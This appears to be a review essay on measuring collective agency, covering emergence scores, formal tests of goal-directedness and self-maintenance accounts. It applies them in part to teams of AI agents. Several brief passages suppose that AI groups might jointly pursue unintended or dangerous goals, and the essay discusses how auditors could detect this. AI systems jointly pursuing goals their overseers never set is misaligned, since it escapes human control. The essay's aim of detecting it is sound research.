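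No agent knows the target or the other agents' guesses. The program that runs the game adds up the guesses, compares the total with the target and tells every agent the result. The group could still have a goal, just as a blindfolded archer who relies on a friend's directions still wants to hit the target. But on the functional conception, an agent must represent how things are, and here only the program represents the group's total.

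Roberts and Goldstone also simulated much simpler players. Each kept its adjustments the same size until the feedback reversed, and then tended to make smaller ones. Groups of these players needed 10.29 rounds on average and human groups needed 10.51, a difference well within chance. The simulated players had no model of the group or of one another. Comparing their emergence scores with those of the language models would show how much of the synergy the rules of the game can produce alone.

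Riedl's macro variable measures the group's distance from the target, but including the target in the calculation does not change Ψ. The target stays fixed during a game, and subtracting a fixed number from every total leaves all the mutual information unchanged. Each raw score would have been the same if Riedl had used the group's total alone or entered the wrong target for every game. The feedback does tie the agents' behaviour to the target, but a group that behaved in the same way around some other number would score just as high.

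In the paper's conclusion, Riedl calls synergy "a structural property of part-whole relationships" and warns against taking it as a sign of sophisticated cognition or consciousness. Riedl adds that such structures also arise in simple systems, including models of how behaviour spreads from person to person. Riedl uses stronger wording elsewhere, describing the theory-of-mind groups as a "goal-directed unit" in the introduction and writing in the online summary that such a group "behaves like a coherent unit, not a committee". The summary also describes both emergence scores as elevated in that condition. This is hard to reconcile with the results of the pairwise test, which 18% of groups in that condition passed, the lowest share of the three conditions.

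Two other papers suggest that AI groups might acquire goals of their own, though neither presents experimental evidence of this. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that fully automated corporations might have motivational states distinct from those of their members. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) suggests that persistence, memory and feedback might in principle turn collectives that carry out given tasks into collectives that could produce knowledge or artefacts of their own.

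Researchers could test for such a goal by modifying the guessing game. Each agent would receive a private aim, such as keeping its guess close to a number of its own, and no prompt would mention the total. If the total still settled at a value that no agent was aiming for, and returned to it in different ways after some of the agents were replaced, a collective goal might explain the pattern. Researchers could then apply formal tests of goal-directedness. Jørgensen and colleagues propose using their test on groups of language models to identify what objective a group appears to optimise. They say it can also sometimes rule out collective agency, which might help to show that AI systems debating each other are not jointly pursuing an unintended goal.

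### Causal emergence inside a trained agent

Other experiments start with systems that already have an objective. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that bring it more reward. In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) trained neural networks this way in six simulated environments, using two learning algorithms and two network designs. The tasks ranged from balancing a pendulum to surviving in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft.

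The parts in this study were 64 units inside a single network. Pigozzi and Levin split the units into two halves, averaged the activity in each, and estimated how much the whole predicted about its future beyond what the halves predicted separately. They repeated this throughout training and described the resulting curve by features such as its trend and number of peaks.

Features of causal emergence from the first fifth of training predicted the final reward in all six environments, and did so better than any single standard measure, such as entropy. Causal emergence did worse than all the standard measures combined in four environments, equally well in one and better in one. Adding it to the combined measures improved the prediction in three environments. It seems to be a convenient summary of how a network is developing, and to contain some information that the other measures lack.

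Pigozzi and Levin also scored, from −1 to 1, whether causal emergence changed during training in the direction associated with higher reward. The score was close to 1 for the pendulum and for a lunar lander, 0.35 and 0.49 for two walking robots, and −0.95 for Crafter. They suggest that Crafter may differ because it requires more early exploration. The standard measures had similar scores, so this pattern is not unique to causal emergence.

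The researchers interpret causal emergence as a measure of "selfhood", or how integrated an agent is, and compare a network to an ant colony whose members coordinate through scent trails. They say their results do not establish whether causal emergence drives learning. Even if it did, that would show little about whether a group is an agent, because every network in the study was trained to maximise a reward, including those that did badly. The data allow a comparison between better and worse learners but include no systems without an objective.

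The study might help to estimate how often agents score high, but the likelihood ratio also depends on how often other systems do, which the study doesn't estimate. The examples of magnets and cellular automata suggest that this rate is far from negligible, so the study alone doesn't justify inferring agency from a high score.

The networks also differ from groups of agents in that the researchers knew where each network began and ended and chose its reward. A network's hidden units have no goals of their own that a collective goal could differ from. With a group of agents, it is disputed where the group begins and ends and whether it has a goal beyond its members' goals.

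### Emergence tied to a task

In their 2026 paper, Riedl and Rosas address part of this problem by tightening the definition, so that behaviour counts as emergent only if the system carries synergy about "task-relevant outcomes". This would exclude the parity of three random bits, unless a task depended on it. It also makes claims of emergence easier to dispute, because whoever makes one has to name the outcome. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory does not specify the parts, the target, the timescale or the redundancy measure, and they ask researchers to justify each choice and try alternatives.

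Riedl and Rosas's example of people working with AI shows that synergy about a task does not require a collective agent. In a study by Riedl and Ben Weidmann, people answered questions first alone and then with an AI. They improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself. Riedl and Rosas argue that neither the person's knowledge alone nor the AI's can account for this improvement, so some of the information must be synergistic. If they are right, and a person and an AI solve a physics problem that neither could have solved alone, we still don't need to suppose that a third agent wanted anything, because the person wanted the answer and the AI had instructions to help.

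Riedl and Rosas also arrange claims about synergy on a ladder of evidence, and they place the guessing experiment on it.

| Kind of claim | Evidence from the guessing experiment |
|---|---|
| Detection | Ψ and pairwise synergy above the null model |
| Localisation | Synergy in pairs rather than triplets, and roles tied to particular agents |
| Causal identification | Random assignment to the three conditions |
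| Control | The theory-of-mind instruction changes how groups coordinate |
| Prediction | A conjecture that awaits testing |

The ladder is better than treating every positive score alike. For example, random assignment provides good evidence that the prompts changed the coordination, but the borderline result of Riedl's analysis is not enough to show that synergy caused success. Riedl and Rosas also warn that synergy in a group's behaviour does not show that the mechanism behind it involves several agents acting jointly. To support a claim about mechanism, they recommend removing parts of the system or comparing models with and without such joint effects.

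A study could reach the top of this ladder without showing that the group is an agent, because each step concerns synergy and how well researchers understand it. Control, for example, means an experimenter can change a group's coordination by changing a prompt, which is possible whether or not the group has a goal of its own.

Emergence scores were attractive because an auditor would not have to guess a group's goals first. Requiring a task-relevant outcome also removes much of that advantage, since the auditor must already have an outcome in mind, and the outcomes that come to mind most easily are the ones that somebody assigned.

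## Goal-directedness as a further condition

If an auditor has to name an outcome anyway, it may be simpler to test for a goal directly. Jørgensen and colleagues propose that a group is an agent when we can predict its behaviour, including its responses to interventions, by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. For example, a delivery team that always arrives by noon might do so only because its usual route is short. But if it still arrives by noon after someone closes the road or takes away a van, we could have predicted this by assuming that it aims to arrive by noon, but not from a record of its usual route.

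### Tests for single agents

The proposal builds on work about single systems. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing what a system does. A device description lists the system's response to each input. An agent description names a goal and supposes that the system mostly takes the best actions for reaching it. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because Newton's laws predict its path better than a wish to reach the ground does. A Go-playing neural network is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

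P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where each M is the average probability that descriptions of that kind assign to the observed behaviour.

Orseau and colleagues tested this method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the method classified it as a device with near certainty. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the method gave odds of about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. For 100 random moves, the method gave a 92% probability of a device, although neither the device description nor the agent description predicted the moves well.

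The weakness of this method is that it uses only what the system actually did. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that the method could mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happened to be the right size to block a pipe, because it would be perfectly suited to stopping the water. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. The rock would stay as it is if the pipe were wider, but a firm that learned its customers had become more sensitive to price would probably change its prices.

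In their main example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right. It has a 75% chance of ending up on the side it chose, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so it should go right. Suppose the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips to the opposite side. A mouse that wants the cheese will go left once it has learned about the change. We can predict this move from the mouse's goal, but not from its old habit of going right.

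In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score a system by how much better a supposed goal predicts its choices than random guessing does. To allow for imperfect agents, they find the most random behaviour that would achieve each level of success the system could have, then use whichever of these behaviours best predicts the real one. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, a mouse that heads towards it 80% of the time scores about 0.28 bits and a mouse that always does so scores 1 bit. A mouse that always runs away also scores 1 bit, unless one adds a minus sign for doing worse than chance.

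In this example, the score equals the mutual information between the cheese's position and the mouse's move. Information theory can therefore help to measure goal-directedness if the analyst includes the environment and specifies an outcome, neither of which Ψ requires. But the calculation also requires trying out different behaviours in the environment, so an auditor can't do it from activity logs alone. The score describes the system only under the observed conditions, and MacDermott and colleagues leave it to future work to use interventions to separate real goals from spurious ones.

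### From many agents to one

None of these methods was designed to find collective agents. Jørgensen and colleagues extend them using causal games, which are diagrams of the decisions each player makes, what those decisions affect and what each player gains. Every variable in the game has a mechanism, the rule that determines its value. A decision's mechanism is a policy, and the policy's context is all the other mechanisms, including the other players' policies.

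A decision-maker responds rationally to a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome, if its policy maximises expected utility in every context c:

policy(c) ∈ argmax over π of E[U | π, c]

This standard of rationality is called best response. The theory also allows weaker standards, such as coming close to the maximum. The words "in every context" matter most because a policy that is optimal only in present circumstances could be so by accident, like the rock in the pipe.

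The next step is to replace the game with a simpler one in which a single agent stands for several players. This requires two translations, one from the players' actions and outcomes to those of the single agent, and one from interventions on the group to interventions in the simpler model. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if the order of the steps makes no difference:

translate(what the group does after an intervention) = what the single agent does after the translated intervention

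The simpler model must match the group for every intervention that has a translation, and also when nobody intervenes. In a strong abstraction, every intervention in the simpler model also corresponds to something one could do to the group. Fitting a goal to past behaviour is much easier than meeting this standard.

### The actor and the critic

The pair of an actor and a critic meets it. Suppose the actor can take action A or action B, and each leads to one of two rooms. Action A leads to the right-hand room 30% of the time and action B 80% of the time. A reward appears in the right-hand room with a probability of 0.9 and in the left-hand room with a probability of 0.2. The expected rewards are:

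A: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41

B: 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.76

The critic loses utility in proportion to the squared difference between its rating and the actual reward, so its best ratings are 0.41 for A and 0.76 for B. The actor's utility is the critic's rating of the action taken, so it chooses B. If someone swaps the two rooms' reward probabilities, the expected rewards become 0.69 for A and 0.34 for B. The critic changes its ratings, and the actor switches to A. A single agent that maximised reward would also choose B before the swap and A after it. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the pair matches the single agent for all values of these probabilities.

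Neither component would do this alone. If someone swapped the rewards but froze the critic's ratings, the actor would keep choosing B and earn less than half as much as before. The critic aims only at accurate ratings, whether the rewards are high or low.

The example began as a puzzle about safety. Kenton and colleagues report that the AI researcher Paul Christiano questioned a way of inferring incentives from such diagrams. If an analyst treats only the critic as an agent, the diagram implies that the system has no incentive to influence which room it ends up in or what reward it gets, but in practice the pair plainly tries to influence both. Kenton and colleagues suggested that a single-agent diagram would also be accurate, and Jørgensen and colleagues proved it.

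The proof assumes a critic that already rates every action correctly. A half-trained critic could lead the actor to the wrong choice, and the pair would not match the single agent. The example is also a limited case of collective action, because the single agent's action is the actor's action and the simpler model leaves out the critic.

### Ruling out a collective agent

Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial if its policy differs in at least two contexts. They prove that a group's decision cannot belong to a non-trivial agent under three conditions:

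- The simpler model is a strong abstraction of the group.
- Every member involved in the decision has a fixed policy, which stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms.
- The simpler model preserves every distinction among the inputs to the decision.

The last condition excludes apparent changes of policy that arise only because the simpler model groups different states together. Suppose a heater switches on at 15 °C and stays off at 19 °C, and the simpler model describes both temperatures as "cool". In winter, most "cool" days are near 15 °C, so the heater usually comes on when it is "cool". In spring, most are near 19 °C, so it usually stays off. In the simpler model, the heater's policy seems to change with the season, although its rule stays the same.

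Whether the result applies to a team of language models depends on what counts as a policy. The weights of a deployed model usually stay fixed. If its policy is the function that turns an entire history of messages into a reply, the policy never changes, and the team can't be a non-trivial agent. But one could treat the history as experience from which the model learns what its actions do, as the mouse learns about the ice over repeated trials. Its policy then changes between trials, and the result doesn't rule out a collective agent.

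Members who share a goal may still not form one agent. In another example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two players each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 2 points if both choose 1, 1 point if both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 and 1. The two players can get stuck at 0 and 0, because neither gains by switching alone, so the single-agent model makes a wrong prediction. The single-agent model would be correct if each player expected the other to adapt and chose accordingly. The prompts in the guessing game gave all ten agents the same goal, but by this test a shared goal would not be enough to make them one agent.

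Kenton and colleagues' algorithm errs in the opposite direction. When they apply it to a person and a robot assistant with a shared utility, it assigns all the decisions to one agent. They regard this as a mistake and say it occurs because the case violates their assumption that the decisions and utilities of different agents are not connected in this way.

### Five countries and 1,000 voters

Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated larger groups. Five countries with 1,000 citizens in total vote on how much to pollute. Each citizen gains from some pollution at home but dislikes too much of it, and also dislikes pollution worldwide. The researchers intervened by making citizens want less pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the resulting votes. They then tried to predict each country's pollution by treating the country as one agent with a utility function of the same form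 as a citizen's.

They compared three voting rules. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the country adopts the median vote. Under random dictatorship, a randomly chosen citizen decides. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels that would occur without intervention.

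| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictatorship | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that treating countries as agents works well under the first two rules and badly under the third. They knew in advance that VCG voting would fit, because a sum of utility functions of this form has the same form. There was no such guarantee for median voting, so its result looks more informative.

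However, the model has so much freedom that a good fit says little about agency. If every country is an agent of this kind, its pollution is

q = α/2 − δQ

where Q is the world total, δ reflects how much the country minds that total, and α reflects how much it wants to pollute. The researchers estimated δ once for each country and trained a neural network to supply a new α for every country after each intervention. But for any five pollution levels at all, setting α = 2(q + δQ) reproduces them exactly. The network could therefore succeed whenever pollution responds to interventions in a regular way, whether or not the countries behave like agents.

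Random dictatorship fails because its outcome depends on a lottery, which no α based on the intervention alone can predict. In any single draw, each country follows one citizen's utility function perfectly, but it has no stable preference from one draw to the next, so it is reasonable to deny that it is an agent. Even so, the simulation mainly separates predictable voting rules from a random one.

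The baseline is also weak because it assumes that interventions change nothing. Orseau and colleagues compared their agent descriptions with device descriptions, and the equivalent here would be a network that predicts pollution directly, without utility functions. A stricter version could also let each country's α depend only on its own citizens. A campaign in one country should then leave every other country's α unchanged, a prediction that could prove false. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept, and it shows how to carry out such a test.

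### Keeping a parity and keeping a total

A test for goals can differ greatly from an emergence score, as two small systems show. The first is the three bits that keep their parity, which have a Ψ of 1. The second is three heaters in a room that needs three units of heat. At each step, the sun supplies zero, one, two or three units at random, independently of earlier steps. The heaters take turns in random order, and each switches on and adds one unit if the total is still below three.

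The total is always three, so its Ψ is zero, like that of the team that always gets back on target. The heaters' settings also give no information about their next settings, which depend on the next amount of sunshine. Every macro variable calculated from those settings therefore has a Ψ, Δ and Γ of zero. A general point in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) explains this result: many possible starting states end up in the goal, so information about the starting state is lost.

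Suppose someone jams one part. If the first bit is stuck at 0, the other two don't make up for it. The system still draws a string with the old parity, but in half of these strings the first bit is a 1 that the jam changes to 0, so the next parity is random. If one heater is stuck off, the other two supply the missing heat whenever two heaters are enough. We can predict this by supposing that the group "wants" three units, but supposing that the bits "want" to preserve their parity leads to a wrong prediction.

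A harder test is to rewire the heaters so that they cool the room. Ordinary heaters would switch on when the total was below three, and make the room colder. But suppose each heater also checks whether switching on makes the room colder, and stays off if it does. A single agent that wanted the total as close to three as possible would also leave them all off.

| | Parity-keeping bits | Ordinary heaters | Heaters that check their effect |
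|---|---|---|---|
| Ψ | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Someone jams one part | Parity becomes random | Others compensate if they can | Others compensate if they can |
| Someone reverses the parts' effect | No outside effect to reverse | They cool a cold room | They stay off |

Only the heaters that check their effect behave like a single agent in both tests, and they score zero on emergence. They don't get stuck like the two players at 0 and 0, because a single heater can always correct an error of one unit. Still, the group has no goal beyond its members' own, since every heater already aims for a total of three. The actor and the critic come closer to the safety worry, because their goal belongs only to the pair.

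### Goals that fit any behaviour

Jørgensen and colleagues introduce their non-triviality condition because a constant utility function treats all outcomes as equally good and so fits any behaviour. The condition excludes systems that never change their policy, such as the rock in the pipe.

The definition doesn't exclude constant utility functions, though. Suppose a roulette wheel becomes biased in a different direction whenever someone moves the table. With a constant utility function, every bias is optimal, so the wheel's response counts as rational in every context. Its behaviour also differs between contexts, so it counts as a non-trivial agent. To exclude the wheel, the definition would also have to require a utility function that ranks some of the outcomes the system can affect above others.

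Even that allows goals that someone invents to fit the behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves that every system has an interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs, though it may be trivial. Any deterministic system even has an interpretation on which its actual behaviour is the only optimal behaviour. A clock, for example, acts exactly as an ideal agent would if it wanted to strike on the hour.

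MacDermott and colleagues recommend defining goals over variables other than the system's own actions, since any deterministic system can look perfectly directed at the goal of doing whatever it does. Another remedy is to penalise complicated goals, as Orseau and colleagues do in the most general version of their method. Reaching an easy goal is little evidence of goal-directedness. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a simulated grid, the score for aiming at it fell, because more of the possible behaviours would have reached it.

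In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that such repairs can make the measurement objective. One of their arguments is that experiments can't fully settle how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and a tennis player may want to win or to win by a certain margin. Experiments can separate some of these goals, for example by replacing the cheese with another food, but there are always further distinctions to test.

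They also argue that the calculations become unmanageable when agents influence one another. If two mice both look for the cheese, one may move away from it because of a poor sense of smell or to mislead the other. To work out which, an observer has to consider what each mouse believes about the other's reasoning. Existing methods for solving such games take time that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical problem for groups, although a group may still have a goal that is hard to measure. An auditor could test for a few dangerous goals without trying to find the single correct description of what the group wants.

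### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further and argue that no system is an agent or a non-agent in itself. Whether it counts as one depends on a reference frame, which consists of four choices:

- where the boundary of the system lies
- which variables to use in deciding whether the system is the source of its actions
- which goals count as meaningful
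- which changes in behaviour count as adaptation

They illustrate the first choice with a person holding a stick, which an observer could treat as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. For the third, they describe a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 °C. One could say that doing so is its goal. The fourth choice affects how observers describe the heaters that check their effect. One observer might say that these heaters adapt when someone rewires them, while another might say that the heaters follow a single fixed rule, "switch on if the room is too cold and this will warm it".

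Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm can label a variable as a decision in one model and not in another, depending on which other variables the researcher includes. If the researcher leaves a real decision out of the model, the algorithm labels that decision's direct effects as decisions. So if a model of a team of AI agents omits the scheduler that gives the orders, the agents that carry them out could look like the source of the team's choices.

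Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reply that if agency were frame-dependent, it would depend on the observer's perspective and not be an objective feature of a system. This is an unwelcome consequence of the view, but it doesn't show that the view is false. Their more substantial argument is that behaviour can mislead, because two systems may behave alike but work quite differently inside. They therefore look for agency in how a system processes information, and require at least that the way it transforms inputs change with its own past activity. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) similarly favours an account in which the cause of an action arises within the system over one based on the intentional stance.

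The strongest realist argument about groups comes from List. As *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) summarises it, social scientists represent certain collectives as goal-directed agents and could not otherwise make sense of their behaviour. If the best explanation of a firm's conduct requires the firm itself to have a goal, that is a good reason to think it has one, much as physicists believe in particles their best theories require.

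Abel and colleagues may be closer to List than they seem. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a principle for choosing one, which is close to List's criterion. An answer that depends on the frame can still be right or wrong, just as a passenger's speed has one definite value relative to the train and another relative to the ground. Once an auditor has fixed the boundary, the variables and the supposed goal, it is a matter of fact whether the group changes its behaviour when someone changes the route to that goal. Auditors who choose different boundaries may still reach different verdicts, so they should report their choice along with the result.

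### Whether a thermostat passes

Thermostats are a useful check, because a condition that counts them as agents would also count a great many groups. McGregor and colleagues describe a long-running dispute in which some authors count simple feedback systems as agents and others say these systems only behave as if they were agents. Orseau and colleagues, following Dennett, place the thermostat on a "knife edge", because the device description, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", is about as short as the agent description, "keep the temperature close to the setting".

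A thermostat alone does not meet Kenton and colleagues' definition because it would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. It falls short of functional agency for the same reason. Kagan and colleagues also exclude it, because its way of processing information never changes. The condition is therefore stricter than it first appears, as long as the interventions include changes to the effects of the system's actions. If an auditor varies only the weather, a thermostat will seem as goal-directed as a person who keeps adjusting the heating.

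Kenton and colleagues add that a thermostat passes if the test includes the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently had they known it would control a cooler. They draw the same distinction for reinforcement learning, where the training process counts as an agent but the finished policy generally does not. A team of AI agents with fixed routines could fail when tested alone and pass when tested together with the developers who revise it. The goal the test reveals may then be the developers' own, just as somebody chose the total of three that the heaters maintain.

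## Self-maintenance as a further condition

The three heaters keep their room at three units of heat, but a cold room does not harm them. On the organisational conception of agency, the goal therefore belongs to whoever chose the number three, not to the heaters. A bacterium's goal of finding food is its own, because the bacterium needs food to survive. If this view is right, it can settle whose goal a system is pursuing, which a test for goal-directedness alone does not.

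Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set out three conditions for agency in 2009. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, restates them as jointly necessary and sufficient:

- Individuality: there is an identifiable system, distinct from its surroundings.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system itself is the source of some of its dealings with its surroundings. Someone who jumps meets this condition, and someone whom the wind pushes does not.
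- Normativity: the system acts according to a goal or norm. An epileptic seizure starts inside a person, but it isn't an action, because the person is not doing it for the sake of anything.

The simplest agent that Barandiaran describes is a protocell, a precursor of living cells in which three kinds of molecule produce one another:

A → B + waste

B → C + membrane molecule

C + food → 2A

The membrane molecules form a skin that holds the reactions together, which makes the protocell an individual. These molecules decay, so B has to replace them fast enough to keep the protocell from falling apart. The membrane has to let food in slowly enough not to burst and quickly enough to keep the reactions going. These are norms that the protocell can fail to meet, and nobody outside it chose them. It meets the asymmetry condition if its membrane regulates what passes through, or more obviously if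 it swims towards food.

Barandiaran bases agency only on organisational emergence, in which different parts do different jobs that together keep the whole going, as in organisms, ecosystems and human organisations. In structural emergence, by contrast, many similar units produce a regular pattern under suitable conditions, as in traffic jams, market bubbles and flocking in Reynolds's model. The line between the two isn't sharp, and Barandiaran places large thunderstorms in between.

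A layer of liquid heated from below forms rolling columns called Bénard cells once the temperature difference between its bottom and top is large enough. The molecules then follow a pattern that their own movements create. Barandiaran accepts this as genuine emergence but not as agency. Every molecule contributes in the same way, and the cells vanish when the heat stops. So even a theory that derives agency from emergence gives no reason to treat a flock's high score as a sign of an agent.

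### Information that keeps a system going

Some researchers have tried to express parts of this view in information theory. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) make the most direct attempt in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*. They count information about the environment as meaningful, or "semantic", if the system needs it to keep existing.

They begin by dividing the world into a system X and an environment Y and choosing a time span τ. They measure how well the system is surviving at the end of that time by its viability, which they define as negative entropy:

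V = −H(X at time τ)

The idea is that a living thing occupies a tiny fraction of the states its matter could be in, so high entropy means that it has probably died. They then scramble the initial correlation between system and environment, let events run on as before, and compare the results:

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

If ΔV is positive, the information was helping the system to survive. To find how much of it mattered, they scramble only some of it, by merging states of the environment so that the system can't tell them apart. If φ is a description of the environment with some states merged, then

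semantic information = the smallest I(X₀; φ(Y₀)) that leaves V unchanged

where X₀ and Y₀ are the initial states.

In their example, an agent stands in the middle of five places in a row, and food is equally likely to be in any of them. The agent knows exactly where the food is, which is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. It can eat anything within one step, so it doesn't need to distinguish the three middle places. Merging them leaves three possibilities with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which amount to about 1.37 bits. The other 0.95 bits are meaningless to the agent. Scrambling all the information sends many agents the wrong way, and after five steps viability is about 22 bits lower. In a variant where the agent moves away from the food, the information has negative value.

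This adds a norm, because information can help or harm the system that has it. Emergence scores include no such norm. The three bits that keep their parity have a Ψ of 1, but they have no semantic information because they have no environment. In the simulated flock of Maisto and colleagues, the predator never catches a bird, so scrambling what the birds' headings reveal about the predator's position would not cause any bird to die.

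However, Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function and that low entropy is an imperfect measure of survival. They note that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a system could keep its entropy low while turning into something else.

A related problem is that the formula treats keeping anything constant as a form of survival. Suppose the heaters have perfect forecasts of each day's sunshine and switch on each morning to make up for any shortfall. If an experimenter swaps forecasts between days, the heaters alone lose no viability, because their settings vary just as much as before. But if the system includes the room, viability falls by two bits, because the room's temperature was constant and now varies. The heaters and room together would then have two bits of "meaningful" information about the sunshine, although a cold room threatens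 neither of them.

One alternative is to define viability as the probability that the system is in a state in which it can maintain itself. Listing those states is extremely hard, even when the system is a bacterium. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that researchers might one day derive the viability function from the system's dynamics. They also suggest treating agency as a matter of degree and searching for the boundaries and timescales at which semantic information is greatest. An auditor could in principle search for collective agents this way, but would need to interfere with what the group knows and see whether it survived, which is impossible with activity logs alone.

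### Boundaries without norms

Other measures are better at finding an individual than at finding what is good for it. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, want a procedure that could identify individuals on an unfamiliar planet, including colonies and societies as well as organisms. They look for sets of variables whose past predicts their future. If S is the system's present state, E that of its environment and S′ the system's next state, their main quantities are:

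A* = I(S; S′)

nC = I(E; S′ | S)

A = I(S; S′ | E)

A* measures the system's autonomy as how well its current state predicts its next one. The "non-closure" nC is how much the environment adds to that prediction. A is a stricter measure of autonomy that counts only what the environment could not have predicted. To find an individual's boundary, a researcher starts with a few variables and looks for others that raise autonomy and lower non-closure when added.

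The two strangers with fixed hats show why an increase in autonomy isn't enough reason to merge two things. Each stranger has an A* of 1 bit, and together they have 2 bits, although they have never met. Adding any unrelated thing that persists also raises A*. Non-closure is a better guide here because it stays at zero when the strangers are combined, so it gives no reason to merge them.

For colonies, Krakauer and colleagues recommend A* − A, which they expect to be high when the colony and its environment have complex synergistic relationships. But this difference equals redundancy minus synergy, since

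A* = Red + Un and A = Un + Syn

where Un is the system's unique information about its next state. If the next state is the XOR of the system's and the environment's present states, A* − A is −1. Elsewhere in the paper, they correctly describe a negative difference as the synergistic case. So the measure would favour a colony that already carries the information its environment provides, and count synergy against it.

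None of these quantities contains a norm. A clock whose hour hand advances reliably has log₂ 12 (about 3.58) bits of autonomy and no non-closure, but the clock is no worse off when it shows the wrong time. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add a separate requirement that an individual correct errors and keep its internal states steady. They say this self-preservation helps to separate living things from merely physical ones. But the formulas do not measure self-preservation, and a variable that the system holds perfectly constant contributes nothing to A*.

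In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) draw the boundary differently, using integrated information theory, which began as a theory of consciousness. Its main quantity, Φ (phi), measures how much a system's causal constraints on itself depend on its being whole. To calculate it, they find the way of cutting the connections between parts that changes those constraints least. Φ is the size of that change. If at least one cut changes nothing, Φ is zero and the parts do not form a single system.

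Albantakis and colleagues' agent is a small simulated creature that moves left and right under falling blocks. It has to catch blocks of two sizes and avoid blocks of two other sizes, and it gets 97.7% of them right. Its network has two sensors, two motors and three units in between. They also built a detailed version in which 72 logic gates do the same job, taking four steps for each step of the larger units. In the state they analysed, the three middle units had a Φ of 0.213, while the 43 gates that make up those units had a Φ of 0.032. They conclude that the system is more autonomous at the macro level, though they could not check every other grouping.

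The causal border runs around the three middle units and excludes the sensors and motors. The sensors only send signals into the network and the motors only receive them, so including either makes Φ zero. Similarly, a team of AI agents that passes work down a line, with nothing coming back, would have a Φ of zero however good its results were. A link from the last agent to the first could raise Φ above zero without giving the team a new goal.

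The macro level also helps to explain the creature's actions. To move left, the creature needs one motor on and the other off. Each motor's state has a cause among the gates, but the combination has a cause only among the larger units. This is a reason to attribute the move to the creature as a whole, but it doesn't add a norm. If the experimenters reversed the task, so that the creature should avoid the blocks it now catches, its success rate would drop to 2.3% while the Φ of its network in any given state stayed the same.

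An earlier paper, *Emergence, Intrinsic Structure of Information, and Agenthood* (Polani, 2006), describes emergence through the structure of a system's information over time or among its components, without any constraint from outside, and links this directly to a definition of agenthood based on information flows. Such flows could help distinguish an agent from its surroundings and show that its behaviour depends on what it senses. But the theory would have to add something like viability before a flow of information could be better or worse for the system.

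Recent work on cellular automata links a system's boundary more closely to self-maintenance. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, calls a region autonomous if changes inside it carry over fully to some later region while changes just outside it hardly do. This resembles a Markov blanket, but the test uses interventions. Doubrovinski considers two kinds of membrane for such a region. If the membrane consists of ordinary cells, random changes to the region will almost certainly break it open. If the rules make the membrane indestructible, the region is just a sealed compartment, which anyone could find from the connections without measuring information. Doubrovinski concludes that an interesting case needs a membrane that repairs itself after damage. Such a boundary would have a standard of success and failure, because a repair can fail.

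### The census of self-replicating rules

Living things also reproduce, and one study has measured synergy in systems that copy patterns. Yin (2026), in *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram*, examined every two-state cellular automaton in which a cell's next state depends on its own state and on how many of its eight neighbours are on. With two states and nine possible counts, each rule specifies the next state for 18 cases, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 rules, including the Game of Life.

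Yin ran each rule from random starting patterns and found patterns that multiplied under 20,152 rules, or 7.69%. In a stricter test, Yin placed a pattern alone on an empty grid and deleted one cell at a time to see whether its structure mattered for copying. From the share of rules that passed, Yin estimates that 1.56% of all rules support self-replication in this stricter sense.

Yin then calculated the O-information of three-by-three patches of cells for 300 replicating rules and 300 others. It averaged −0.30 for the replicating rules and −0.24 for the others, so both groups were mostly synergistic, the replicating rules slightly more so. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻¹²), but it isn't large. Yin's rank test implies that a random replicating rule has more synergy than a random non-replicating one about two times in three.

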